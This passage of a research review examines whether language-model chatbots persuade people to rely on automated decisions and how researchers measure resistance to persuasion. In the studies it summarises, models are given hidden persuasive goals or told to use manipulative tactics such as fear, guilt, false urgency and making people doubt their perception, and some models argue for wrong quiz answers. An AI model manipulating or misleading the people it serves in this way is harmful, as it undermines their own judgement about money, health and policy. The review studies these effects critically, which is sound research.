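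People who read neutral explanations followed the AI more often than people who saw only its prediction (p = 0.03). The mildly persuasive explanations did no better than the neutral ones, and the extremely persuasive ones seem to have done slightly worse. Marusich and colleagues suggest that people didn't find the extreme explanations convincing, which is plausible because the text was exaggerated and manipulative. People also took much longer to answer after reading them.

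Having an explanation at all therefore seems to matter more than how forceful it is. Similarly, facts worked better than psychological techniques in political conversations. But this study is weaker evidence about conversations, because participants couldn't ask the AI anything. A model might use persuasive language more skilfully if it could respond to a person's doubts.

Accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups. In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues separated cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. People followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. But the explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, so they did not make people better at judging when to follow the AI.

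This might leave accuracy looking unchanged because the expected gain is small. The AI was right in roughly 70% of cases, so if explanations led people to follow five more predictions in every hundred, whether right or wrong, they would gain 3.5 correct answers and lose 1.5, a net gain of two. An experiment with 80 people per type of explanation could easily miss a difference that small. For accuracy to stay exactly the same, the rate of reliance on wrong predictions would have had to rise more than twice as much as the rate of reliance on right ones.

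So explanations could have helped a little without the researchers noticing. They could also do harm where the AI is less accurate. If the AI were right in only 40% of cases, its explanations would sound just as good, but with the same increase in reliance, people would get one fewer answer right per hundred.

Persuasive language may also have interfered with people's own judgement. About 30% of people who saw the prediction alone were more accurate than the AI, as were 31% of those who also read a neutral explanation, compared with about 23% of those who read either kind of persuasive explanation. This difference wasn't statistically significant, so it only justifies another test with more people.

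### Handing over the decision in advance

People can look at a recommendation before deciding whether to follow it, but delegating the decision removes that check. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* reports an experiment in which 240 Americans each chose 30 times whether to delegate, with a bonus of up to £3 for good performance.

The participants had ten sentences to check for grammar mistakes, ten day trips to plan and ten questions about pictures to answer. Before each item, they chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. Afterwards they saw the correct answer and the AI's, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

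The researchers report a coefficient of about 1.6 to 1.8 for the link between believing that the AI would be right and delegating to it. This number is on a logarithmic scale and means little by itself. To convert it into an odds ratio, one raises the mathematical constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the coefficient:

odds ratio = *e*^1.6 to *e*^1.8 ≈ 5 to 6

This describes the largest possible difference in belief, between certainty that the AI will be wrong (0) and certainty that it will be right (100). Few conversations could change a belief that much. For a 10-point difference, the coefficient is a tenth as large, and the odds are only about 1.2 times as high. The table's last column shows what these odds would mean for someone who would otherwise delegate half the time.

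| Difference in belief that the AI is right | Odds of delegating | Share of decisions delegated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 50% |
| 10 points | 1.2 times as high | 54% |
| 20 points | 1.4 times as high | 58–59% |
| 50 points | 2.2 to 2.5 times as high | 69–71% |
| 100 points | 5 to 6 times as high | 83–86% |

If these figures reflected cause and effect, a chatbot that raised the saver's confidence in an investment app by 20 points would make her delegate about 8 or 9 more of every 100 decisions. That increase would be useful to the company that runs the app, but modest.

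But the researchers measured people's beliefs and didn't try to change them by persuasion, so the figures may not describe cause and effect. People who generally trust automation might both expect more of the AI and enjoy handing work to it. This explanation is less likely because the result was much the same after the researchers adjusted for answers to a questionnaire about trust in automation, but a few questions can't capture every difference between people. Participants also had to rate the AI just before each choice, and someone who has just given it an 80% chance of being right may feel silly refusing its help.

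Even if believing in the AI does cause people to delegate, the source of the belief could matter. These participants had watched the AI succeed on some items and fail on others, and had then seen the correct answers. A chatbot's statement that an app chooses well is much weaker evidence, and people may be less willing to act on a belief based on it.

Comparing the three tasks doesn't settle the question. People delegated more on travel and pictures, where the AI was more accurate, but they may just have found planning trips tedious. A better test would tell randomly chosen groups different true facts about the same AI, such as its best or worst recent results, and count how often each group delegated.

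Delegation was associated with people's confidence in themselves as well as their beliefs about the AI. When the researchers included self-confidence in the analysis, 10 extra points of it went with about 14% lower odds of delegating. A persuader might therefore get someone to delegate by making her doubt her own judgement, without saying anything about the machine. This can be honest, for instance if the chatbot shows her an accurate record of her bad fund choices, but it would be manipulation if the chatbot exaggerated her mistakes to make her feel helpless.

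The experiment also shows that beliefs about an AI can carry over from one task to another. People whose belief in the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next about 3 points higher, even though skill at picture questions is little evidence of skill at grammar. Because the order of the tasks was random, the researchers could check whether the AI's actual accuracy in one task predicted people's expectations in the next. It did, as long as they left people's stated beliefs out of the calculation. This result is better evidence of cause and effect than the link between belief and delegation.

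A similar spread might help a chatbot that argues for automated decisions, because someone impressed by its arguments may expect it to choose funds well too. The AI in this experiment didn't argue for anything, however. Such a mistaken belief could also be slow to correct. Within each task, people changed their beliefs only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

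### Preferring a human and following the machine

People's stated preferences don't always predict how much they use advice. In three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people in total, Kappes and colleagues found that most preferred advice from a human, but that advice from an AI moved them about equally. A survey of these people would have suggested that an AI adviser would have little influence on them. Their preference for a human also wouldn't have shown up in a measure of how far they moved towards the advice, such as the weight of advice.

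A saver may sincerely prefer a human adviser and still accept a machine's figure. She may want someone to complain to, or enjoy the conversation, and neither reason implies that the figure is wrong. Once she sees the figure, she may judge it by whether it sounds sensible.

Her preference could still affect what she does outside an experiment, where she has to choose an adviser before she gets any advice. If she prefers a human, she may never open the app. Acceptance would then matter more for whether she seeks a machine's advice than for whether she follows it. But her preference does less to keep her away from that advice as chatbots become part of the search engines and banking apps people already use, because people then get the advice without choosing a machine.

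### Beliefs and commitments in three domains

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study to measure both opinions and actions. In nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, Google DeepMind tested its own model, Gemini 3 Pro. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement.

About a third of the participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as getting them to oppose a policy or prefer the riskier of two funds, and instructions not to deceive them. Another third talked to a model with the same kind of goal but with instructions to use manipulative tactics. The rest turned over cards that argued for one side. All the results are therefore comparisons with a one-sided text, so "no difference" means that the model did no better than the cards, though it may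 still have had an effect.

Everyone rated their position from 0 to 100 before and after. Akbulut and colleagues then counted two kinds of change:

- *Belief strengthening* applies to people who started out neutral or on the side that the model or cards supported. They counted if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.
- A *belief flip* applies to people who started on the opposite side. They counted if they crossed the midpoint.

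These definitions make the results easy to count, but they treat some small changes as successes and some large ones as failures. For example, someone who moved from 49 to 51 counts as having flipped, while someone who moved from 10 to 45 does not.

The participants then had two chances to act. They could commit in principle by signing a petition about the policy or asking to consult a financial or health adviser. They could also commit money by donating some of their bonus to a campaign group, investing an extra bonus in the mix of funds they had chosen, or giving up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were invented, but participants didn't learn this until the end.

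The researchers report odds ratios, but their counts also allow a comparison of percentages:

| Outcome | Cards | Model with a goal | Model told to manipulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Public policy** | | | |
| Belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **Finance** | | | |
| Belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
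| Belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| **Health** | | | |
| Belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effects in finance. Among people who had put most of an imaginary sum into the other fund, 62% switched to the fund the model favoured after talking with it, compared with 35% after reading the cards. This result is closest to the saver's situation, since choosing how to divide the money is nearly a decision. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation helped people understand the details better than the cards did.

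The effects on actions were smaller. The increases in petition signing and bonuses invested were statistically significant, but the increases in donations and requests for a financial adviser were not. In health, the model told to manipulate people flipped more beliefs than the cards did, but neither model detectably changed what people did.

Even the significant effects on actions need careful interpretation. Participants saw only a petition that matched their final opinion, and signatures counted only if they were for the model's side. So the more people the model won over, the more could count as signing, even if nobody became more willing to sign petitions. A rough check is to assume that everyone who flipped, started out neutral or started out on the favoured side ended up on that side. About half of these people signed in each of the three groups (49%, 50% and 52%). The model therefore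 seems to have changed which petition people would sign more than how willing they were to sign one.

The investment result does not show whether people followed the model's advice, because they staked the bonus on whatever mix of funds they had chosen. Someone who ignored the advice and then invested would still count. The rise from 52% to 60% may show that the conversation made people more confident in their plan, whether or not it came from the model.

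The weak results in health may be due more to the cards the model was compared with than to people's resistance. The health cards were presented as reviews from other users, and they changed more minds than the policy or finance cards. Participants also rated the model as less knowledgeable, less helpful and more repetitive on health than on the other subjects. Akbulut and colleagues think its built-in safeguards may have made it stick rigidly to the information in its instructions.

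Police use of live facial recognition, one of the three policies covered in both the UK and the US, was the topic closest to automated decisions. The published results combine it with the other policies.

### Manipulative tactics and their results

Telling a model to manipulate people made it do so more often. In the policy conversations, another language model checked each reply for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to use them and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal.

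These percentages are approximate. The checking model agreed well with experts on clear examples, but it matched ordinary readers' judgement only 57% of the time on a set of difficult cases. The difference between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably too large to come from such errors.

The extra manipulation had no detectable benefit on policy. The two models had nearly the same success with opinions, petitions and donations, although one used manipulative tactics in more than three times as many replies. In finance and health, the instruction to manipulate sometimes helped, raising the rate of belief strengthening from 42% to 49% in finance and the rate of belief flips from 41% to 55% in health. The researchers didn't count tactics in those conversations, so it isn't clear whether the tactics were responsible.

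People were less likely to change their minds when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it cast doubt on sources such as the news or attacked another group. The model may have used fear and guilt more with people who were already resisting its arguments, so this doesn't show that those appeals backfire. The researchers also tested many combinations of tactic and outcome without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these associations may be due to chance.

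Transcripts are therefore an unreliable guide to how much a model has influenced people, which makes harmful persuasion harder to detect. A model can use few recognisable tricks and still move most people towards a particular fund. Transcripts are still useful for identifying attempts at manipulation, which are wrong even when they fail.

### Why the two can move separately

People could come to rely more on automated decisions without becoming more accepting of them. People in Kappes's experiments followed an AI's investment advice even though they preferred a human's. In the flood-barrier experiment, people who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly were more likely to end up agreeing with the assistant, although they rated its honesty and fairness lower. Yazan and colleagues suggest that these people may have overrated their ability to judge the assistant's arguments, or followed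 its advice without thinking highly of it.

Experiencing automated decisions does not necessarily make people more accepting of them later. American workers managed by an algorithm did not become more supportive of automated public decisions. A saver could follow a chatbot's advice for years and still say that pension schemes should employ people to choose funds.

People could also become more accepting of automated decisions without changing their behaviour. No experiment has shown this, but in the health results, people changed their preference between two supplements without becoming more willing to pay for one. Differences between countries also suggest that beliefs and actions can change separately. Participants in India were more likely than those in the UK and the US to make commitments on policy and health, although their beliefs strengthened less often. Those figures combine the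 model conversations with the cards, so they reflect general willingness to act as well as persuasion.

Unlike changing an opinion, acting on it may take money or effort, or mean giving up control. A persuader who wants action has to address those obstacles directly. Explaining what one donation achieves seems to have helped in the charity experiment, and an investment company's chatbot might offer to move just £50 as a trial.

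A chatbot that recommends a fund and gives its reasons can persuade someone to follow the recommendation without mentioning automation or changing their opinion of it. If language models do increase reliance on machines, much of the increase may come from ordinary recommendations like this one, and surveys about AI would not detect it.

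## How resistance to persuasion is measured, and what strengthens it

People's ratings of an idea can stay the same after a persuasive conversation even if they didn't resist the argument. Suppose a chatbot argues that software should decide benefit claims, and four people rate the idea the same before and after the conversation. Only the first person resisted, by thinking about the argument and finding it weak. The second doesn't care who decides benefit claims, the third was watching television and typed "ok" ten times, and the fourth had already given the idea the highest possible rating.

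*Resistance to persuasion* means keeping a position, or changing it less than others do, when someone argues against it. A control group can show that a conversation had little effect on average, but not why a particular person's rating stayed the same. Researchers therefore also look at how confident people are, what they type, whether they notice the attempt to persuade them, and what they do afterwards.

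### Ratings and confidence

The size of the shift in people's ratings is the easiest measure to collect, but it can mislead even when everyone pays attention. Someone who starts at 95 on a 100-point scale can rise by only 5 points, however good the argument is. An average can also hide movement in both directions. If half of a group rises by 10 points and the other half falls by 10, the average change is zero even though everyone moved. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) worry about this because a chatbot that persuades most people might strengthen the beliefs of those who resist it.

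*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) separates two kinds of change. A *belief switch* means abandoning one's original side, and a *belief shift* is a change in conviction towards or away from the AI's side. Suppose someone is 90% sure that she opposes automated benefit decisions, and after the conversation she still opposes them but is only 60% sure. On a yes-or-no question, she would appear fully resistant, although one more conversation might change her mind.

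Confidence ratings would detect this, but the law-school experiment showed that they don't measure whether the confidence is justified. They also can't distinguish someone who found the argument weak from someone who wasn't paying attention, since both may be as confident as they were before.

### Arguing back

*Counterarguing* means producing objections to a persuasive message, aloud or in thought. People often type their objections, so a transcript can show counterarguing that a rating can't. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a series of experiments, which Tomaino ran with a colleague, Jung, on whether people counterargue less when they think their partner is an AI.

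Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies they received and always argued against their original view. Some participants believed they were talking to a chatbot, and others to another participant.

If real people had written half of the replies, the two groups would have read different arguments, probably of different lengths and at different speeds. Any of these differences could have affected how much they changed their minds. Using the same model for both groups removes most of them, so if one group was persuaded more than the other, the reason should be what people believed about their partner. The match wasn't perfect, because the model was also told to present itself as either a person or an AI, which may have changed its wording a little.

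People who thought they were talking to an AI were easier to persuade and disagreed less openly. They used fewer negations, fewer words like "but" and "however", and fewer statements defending their own position.

Tomaino attributes this to how persuadable people think an AI is. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many said its position was hard-coded or that it couldn't really hold an opinion. Arguing with it therefore seemed pointless. But when people argue, they come up with more reasons for what they already believe, which strengthens the belief. People who don't bother to argue don't strengthen their beliefs in this way.

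The researchers tested the explanation in three ways. When they told people that the AI could be persuaded, people argued with it more and its advantage over a supposed human shrank. The same happened when they gave people the goal of persuading their partner. The advantage disappeared when people read a message they couldn't answer.

These tests make the explanation much more convincing than a simple correlation between arguing and holding firm would. But each test could have changed something besides arguing. For example, a person who hears that an AI can be persuaded may also conclude that it is less sure of its facts.

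Transcripts also miss objections that people keep to themselves. Someone who thinks an AI can't be persuaded may notice a flaw in its argument but see no reason to point it out. Counting words like "but" as signs of resistance can also mislead, since "I never trusted software, but you've convinced me" expresses agreement.

In the experiments where models beat champion debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues varied who wrote the messages without telling people who had written them. Tomaino kept the writer the same and varied who people believed it was. A chatbot that openly identifies itself as an AI might have two advantages, because it supplies more information and people argue with it less. Nobody seems to have tested whether the two effects add up.

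### When people discount an AI

Other findings suggest that knowing a partner is an AI matters less. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that an AI could talk people out of conspiracy theories whether or not they recognised it as an AI. This is compatible with Tomaino's results if the AI label affects how much people change their minds rather than whether they do. The subject may also matter, because a conspiracy theory rests on claims that evidence can contradict, while a preference for morning exercise mostly doesn't.

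Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) found in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* that written messages were just as persuasive when labeled as AI-generated. Tomaino's explanation predicts that a label will make little difference for written messages, because readers can't exchange arguments with them.

A University of Michigan finding that people discount an AI that disagrees with them does not necessarily contradict Tomaino's findings. Tomaino compared a supposed AI with a supposed person when both disagreed. People could give less weight to an AI that disagrees than to one that agrees, and still give even less to a person who disagrees.

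It also matters whether people can reply. Suppose an investment app tells the saver in a single line that her fund is a poor choice. Tomaino's results give no reason to think she would dismiss this less readily than a note from a human adviser. But if a chatbot discusses the fund with her for ten minutes, her reluctance to argue with a machine could affect whether she is persuaded.

None of these experiments tested an AI arguing that AI should make more decisions. People might start arguing again if they thought the chatbot was promoting itself. They might also argue even less, because they see no point in explaining AI's faults to a chatbot.

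If arguing back strengthens whatever a person already believes, it protects wrong opinions as well as right ones. The saver could talk herself into keeping an expensive fund by thinking of a new reason to keep it every time the chatbot mentions the fees. A model may also keep arguing for a wrong answer, as the consultants who challenged GPT-4 found, so MIT Sloan advises checking its answers outside the chat.

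### Objecting to the chatbot itself

Some people resist persuasion by rejecting the speaker. In a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, a chatbot called DebunkBot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories, and their belief fell on average. Brown, Wardle and Scales later used statistical modelling and close reading to analyse how participants resisted in the published transcripts. Resistance was especially important among the people most invested in a theory.

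Some of them dismissed the chatbot as naive. One called it a model that "can't distinguish nuance" and believes whatever it is told. Another wrote, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." A third didn't accept official government sources as proof that the government was being open. Wardle and colleagues call this *negative anthropomorphism*, which means attributing unflattering human qualities such as gullibility to a machine and using them as a reason to reject its arguments.

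A count of negations would treat the objection that a chatbot believes everything officials write like any other, but it calls for a different response. The chatbot can supply a source when someone disputes a date, whereas citing another official source to someone who thinks it believes everything officials write will only confirm that opinion.

The transcripts don't show that thinking the chatbot was naive caused people to resist. Someone determined to keep a belief may call the chatbot gullible as a convenient way to end the argument. Wardle and colleagues recommend asking people how they think an AI works before the conversation starts, which would help because their answers couldn't be excuses invented during the argument.

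They also criticise researchers for relying on ratings taken before and after a conversation. A chatbot adapts to each person, so no two participants receive the same treatment, and a single average hides how differently they responded. This is a good reason to read transcripts, but it doesn't undermine the average as an estimate of the effect of assigning people to such a conversation, which is often what a regulator or a company wants to know.

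Objections of this kind could be especially damaging to a case for automated decisions. A person who thinks a chatbot is naive about the government can still accept its point about the moon landings. But if she thinks it is naive about a software company's published error rates, she has reason both to reject its argument and not to let a similar machine decide her benefit claim. She might be right, since a company has an interest in publishing flattering figures.

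### Noticing the attempt

Researchers can also ask whether people noticed an attempt to persuade them. Noticing is a poor measure of resistance by itself, because people who knew about the attempt in the Trump and Harris experiment were still swayed, as were those who recognised the bias in Fisher's experiment.

Resistance to persuasion may depend more on what people know about the attempt than on whether they notice it. In Gallegos's study, participants could see from an AI label who had written a message, but not what the writer wanted. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr let people read a chatbot's instructions, including its aim, their opinions shifted half as much. A warning about possible bias discloses more than a label but less than the instructions, and *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which persuasion persisted despite such a warning. These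 studies used different topics and chatbots, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Asking people whether a chatbot was trying to persuade them can also suggest the idea to them, so someone who had never thought about its motives may say yes.

### Can a questionnaire predict who will resist?

If some people are consistently easier to persuade, a questionnaire might identify them in advance. The most detailed data on this come from *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), in which 770 Italian adults each talked to one model about one topic (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation) once a week for four weeks. Each conversation had ten messages from each side. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

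Before each conversation, people answered questions about their personality, their trust in language models and how much they enjoyed difficult thinking. Afterwards they rated, from 1 to 100, how strongly they still held to their original arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views.

The models had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the person's opening argument and keep to the subject, but they had no position to defend. Cards on the screen encouraged people to ask for details, give reasons why the model was wrong, or question its certainty. These transcripts therefore can't show how much people argue with an AI when nobody prompts them to.

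*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) looked for traits that predicted a change of opinion. Trust in language models was the best predictor. People who were more agreeable, more extraverted or who enjoyed difficult thinking more also reported changing their views more.

How much these traits explain depends on the method. A flexible machine-learning method accounted for 34% of the variation in reported opinion change. A more conventional statistical model accounted for 17%, using people's traits and everything else the researchers had measured, including the topic, the language model and the emotional tone of the messages. It accounted for 55% when it also allowed each person to have their own typical level of change.

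The jump from 17% to 55% is the most informative of these results. It means people differed consistently from one another over the four weeks, but mostly in ways the questionnaires didn't capture. Even the machine-learning method's predictions were typically off by about 25 points on the 100-point scale. A company could use such a questionnaire to find a group somewhat easier to persuade on average, but it couldn't reliably pick out individuals.

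The paper's title is too strong, because the study had no control group and people reported their own opinion change. Those who trust AI may be more willing to say it influenced them. People's attachment to their original arguments was much steadier, typically moving by about 10 points from one week to the next. Carrillo and colleagues suggest treating the reported change as a sense of having been influenced rather than as a lasting change of belief.

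Also, only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four conversations. People who found arguing with an AI pointless or irritating had reason to leave, so the sample may lack some of the most resistant people.

"Susceptible" may be the wrong word for some of those who changed their views, since a person who enjoys thinking should change her mind after hearing a good objection. The link between trust and being persuaded is more worrying, especially since trust was also the factor most closely associated with willingness to delegate in the 2026 survey of American adults. If the same people are both easier to persuade and readier to hand over decisions, a chatbot promoting automation would persuade them easily. But the two results come from different samples in different countries, and neither shows that trust is the cause.

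### Refusing, and learning when to refuse

Refusal to do what a persuader asks is the measure of resistance closest to reliance. It is imperfect, because people whose opinion has changed completely may still refuse because they lack the money, and others may follow a suggestion they would have followed anyway.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes a quiz that deals with the second problem. In the main experiment, 888 quiz takers earned money for correct answers to ten two-choice questions about trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some took the quiz alone, and others chatted with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person. The human persuaders earned money whenever the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for.

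For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer, so a quiz taker who ignored her partner would still agree with it about half the time. People agreed with Claude 67.5% of the time and with the human persuaders 59.9% of the time. Relative to the 50% baseline, Claude had roughly 1.8 times as much influence as the human persuaders.

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. The table shows how the others did:

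| Partner | Correct when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Claude's advantage over the human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on. It began at about 13 points and fell by about one point with each further question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. The human persuaders' success didn't change. A second experiment with another model, DeepSeek v3, found a similar decline from a smaller lead, although it reused the human data from the first experiment.

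Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Agreement with its wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while agreement with its correct answers didn't fall detectably. If the decline was steady, people accepted about 53% of its wrong answers at the start and 39% at the end. Someone taking the quiz alone would have chosen the wrong answer about 30% of the time, so Claude was still misleading people at the end, though less often.

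Liu and colleagues think people learned that Claude was unreliable. When quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, their later agreement with Claude was 60.5%, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference (60.0% and 59.1%). This comparison wasn't randomised, and people who stay confident may know more and be harder to persuade. But that should also be true of people with human persuaders, so it can't easily explain the difference.

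It isn't clear why a person's wrong arguments did less damage than a machine's. Quiz takers knew their partner could be a person or a machine, and many probably recognized Claude because its messages were about five times as long as the human ones. If so, the result resembles the algorithm aversion in Dietvorst's studies. Claude also used words like "completely" and "totally" more often, and people may find a confident mistake harder to forgive. Or they may have tired of Claude's style, since another model detected more repeated rhetorical devices in its messages than in the human ones.

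Whatever the cause, this is the most useful kind of resistance in these studies, because people became harder to mislead with no detectable drop in how easily they could be helped. But it depended on their knowing some of the answers. Someone whose benefit claim is rejected by a machine usually sees only that one decision and may never learn whether it was right. A saver might need ten years to find out that her fund did badly, and even then the cause could be bad luck rather than a bad choice.

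### Training people to resist

Disclaimers and verification buttons are meant to help people when they receive advice. Fan and colleagues tried to prepare people beforehand with LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which participants play the part of a language model in training.

The tutorial has three stages. People first predict the next word in a text, as a model does when it learns from large amounts of writing. They then answer questions by imitating example answers. Finally, they choose the better of two acceptable replies, which is how companies teach models to give answers people like. A score on the screen goes up or down with each choice.

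The researchers randomly assigned American adults to the tutorial or to an 11-minute video about the history of AI. Each participant then interacted with one of three AI agents. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, and another tried to get money for no particular reason. The third helped people choose a hotel and promoted certain hotels by labelling them "Featured". The researchers counted participants as persuaded if they agreed to pay or chose a promoted hotel, and analysed the results of 274 people.

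The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the tutorial (an odds ratio of 0.58). If half of the untrained people were persuaded, about 37% of the trained people would be. The result is very uncertain. The margin of error on the odds ratio runs from 0.34 to 0.99, so the true figure in this example could be anywhere from about 25% to almost 50%.

The money was imaginary, and the researchers told participants so in advance. People may be more generous with imaginary money, or less careful about a stranger who asks for it. Even so, only 32.4% of the untrained group agreed to pay the agent with no cause. OpenAI reported success rates of up to 57% on a version of this test in which another model plays the target. Testing models instead of people could therefore make humans look less resistant than they are.

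The tutorial seems to have reduced helpful persuasion too. The share of people persuaded was lower in all three situations, including the charity appeal and the hotel search. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the training may make people more resistant to requests in general, whether honest or manipulative.

They also see signs of better judgement. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity on average ($71.81 compared with $62.54) and less to the agent with no cause ($43.18 compared with $60.82). But these averages exclude everyone who refused, and the tutorial had changed who refused. If it put off less enthusiastic donors, the average donation would rise without anyone becoming more generous.

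In the hotel results, people's impressions of the agent were again a poor guide to how well they resisted it. Trained people rated the agent as more persuasive and more truthful than untrained people did, but a smaller share of them chose the hotel it promoted. They also spent about a third longer talking to it, so they may have compared the hotels more carefully.

It isn't clear which part of the tutorial worked. People who took it scored higher on a questionnaire about understanding AI, but neither those scores nor their trust in AI accounted for the drop in persuasion. Trust fell by similar amounts in both groups. The tutorial also contained examples of manipulation and had people choose persuasive messages about losing weight, so a lesson on sales techniques with no mention of AI might have worked just as well. People who have just learned how models persuade can also guess that the researchers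 hope they will say no.

The persuasion attempt came soon after the tutorial, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts. It also didn't test whether people become better at judging recommendations, which would require the agent to recommend good and bad options at random, as Claude did in the quiz. A saver who left the tutorial suspicious of every recommendation would be more likely to avoid a bad fund, but would also turn down the cheap index fund that could save her about £5,600.

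## What one-person trials and small samples can show

Fan and colleagues analysed data from 274 people and still couldn't tell whether their tutorial reduced persuasion a little or a lot. Many claims about persuasive chatbots rest on far fewer people. The only published trial to test this report's exact question asked a model to argue for leaving more decisions to AI, and its author seems to have been the only participant.

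### A journalist asks to be convinced

In July 2026, the technology journalist Becca Caddy typed "Convince me humans should outsource more decisions to AI" into ChatGPT. She describes the conversation in TechRadar's *I asked ChatGPT to change my mind about something I strongly believed*. She already worried that people were too willing to hand their judgement to chatbots. She used her own account, where ChatGPT had stored the basics of her job and some of her opinions.

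ChatGPT first argued that people are terrible at making decisions and already rely on doctors, financial advisers and GPS, so AI just continues the trend. Caddy found this simplistic but not unreasonable. She objected that these systems are built by companies whose interests may differ from their users'. ChatGPT answered that human advisers have incentives too, since friends are biased and financial advisers earn fees. She thought this was fair but wasn't convinced.

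Two other replies impressed her more. One was about the purpose of making decisions. If the purpose is to get the best outcome, leaving decisions to AI is attractive, but if it is to develop the person who decides, too much delegation looks dangerous even when it works. According to the other, the most interesting form of her objection might be that people experience AI as though it were acting in their interests. Caddy writes that the question about purpose made her start taking the argument more seriously, but she still didn't believe that people should outsource more decisions to AI.

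The article gives little reason to think that ChatGPT "almost" changed Caddy's mind, as the headline has it. She didn't rate her opinion before or after the conversation, so it may have changed a lot or not at all. The two replies she admired also support the case against delegation at least as well as the case for it. The first gives a reason to keep making your own decisions, and the second is a sharper version of her own objection. She could easily have found the conversation better than she expected without moving closer to its conclusion.

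Caddy suspected that ChatGPT had found the kind of argument she was most likely to enjoy, because she has spent years writing about technology from the viewpoint of psychology and philosophy. She may be right, but ChatGPT might have asked someone with a different background the same question. She could have checked by repeating her request in a chat with no access to her stored details. Mikah Sargent took this precaution in TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) when he tested whether ChatGPT would abandon a correct answer under pressure, using a separate temporary chat for each test with personalisation turned off. In the UK political experiments, giving models personal details added less than a point to their persuasive effect, which counts a little against Caddy's explanation.

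### What one person's answer says about everyone else

Suppose ChatGPT's argument would persuade a fixed share of a population, and Caddy was chosen at random from that population. She was the only person tested and was not persuaded, so the exact 95% interval for the share runs from 0% to 97.5%. The upper limit is high because an argument that persuades 97.5% of people still fails on one person in 40, and she might be one of those people. If she had been persuaded, the interval would have run from 2.5% to 100%. Either result would rule out almost nothing. Lowering the upper limit to 5% would take 72 randomly chosen people, all of them unpersuaded.

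Caddy wasn't chosen at random, either. She writes about AI for a living and picked a subject she had a firm opinion on, so she was probably harder to persuade than most people. But she had also asked to be convinced, which may have made her more willing to listen.

The bigger problem is that the trial had no control. Even if she had moved 10 points, listing the arguments on both sides herself might have moved her as far. She also knew what the trial was about and planned to publish the result. A technology writer may not want to tell her readers that a chatbot won her over, or may think that being won over would make a better story. The trial had no second person to judge her opinion without knowing which conversation she had just had.

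Caddy also did not record whether she left any decisions to AI afterwards. 1News' *I asked AI to help me make my decisions for a week* (2026) does cover behaviour. Its writer set out to let ChatGPT choose clothes, meals and conversations for a week, starting with crumpets and a Nina Simone record. But the writer delegated these decisions for an article, not because a chatbot had argued for it, and a bad choice of breakfast does little harm.

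ChatGPT doesn't persuade everybody, since one person heard the case for outsourcing decisions and rejected it. People also don't always need persuading before they delegate, since another person outsourced decisions without needing to hear the case. These two examples don't show how common either reaction is.

Single cases are also good for finding ideas to test. Caddy's case suggests that a model might do better with sceptics if it concedes their objections and asks questions. The available evidence suggests otherwise, since models in the UK experiments did worse when they drew out people's views at length before arguing than when they followed the basic instruction. But those results are averages over ordinary participants, and a convinced sceptic might react differently.

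### A stronger trial with one participant

A trial with one participant can be rigorous. Doctors have used *N-of-1 trials* for about 40 years to find out which treatment works for a particular patient. *Digital N-of-1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* (Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid, 2026) describes a design in which the patient switches between treatments several times, usually in random order, and records the outcome each time. A six-week trial of treatments A and B might run A, B, B, A, B, A. Repetition shows how much the patient's results vary even when the treatment stays the same, and the random order makes it unlikely that one treatment is always tested in the patient's better weeks.

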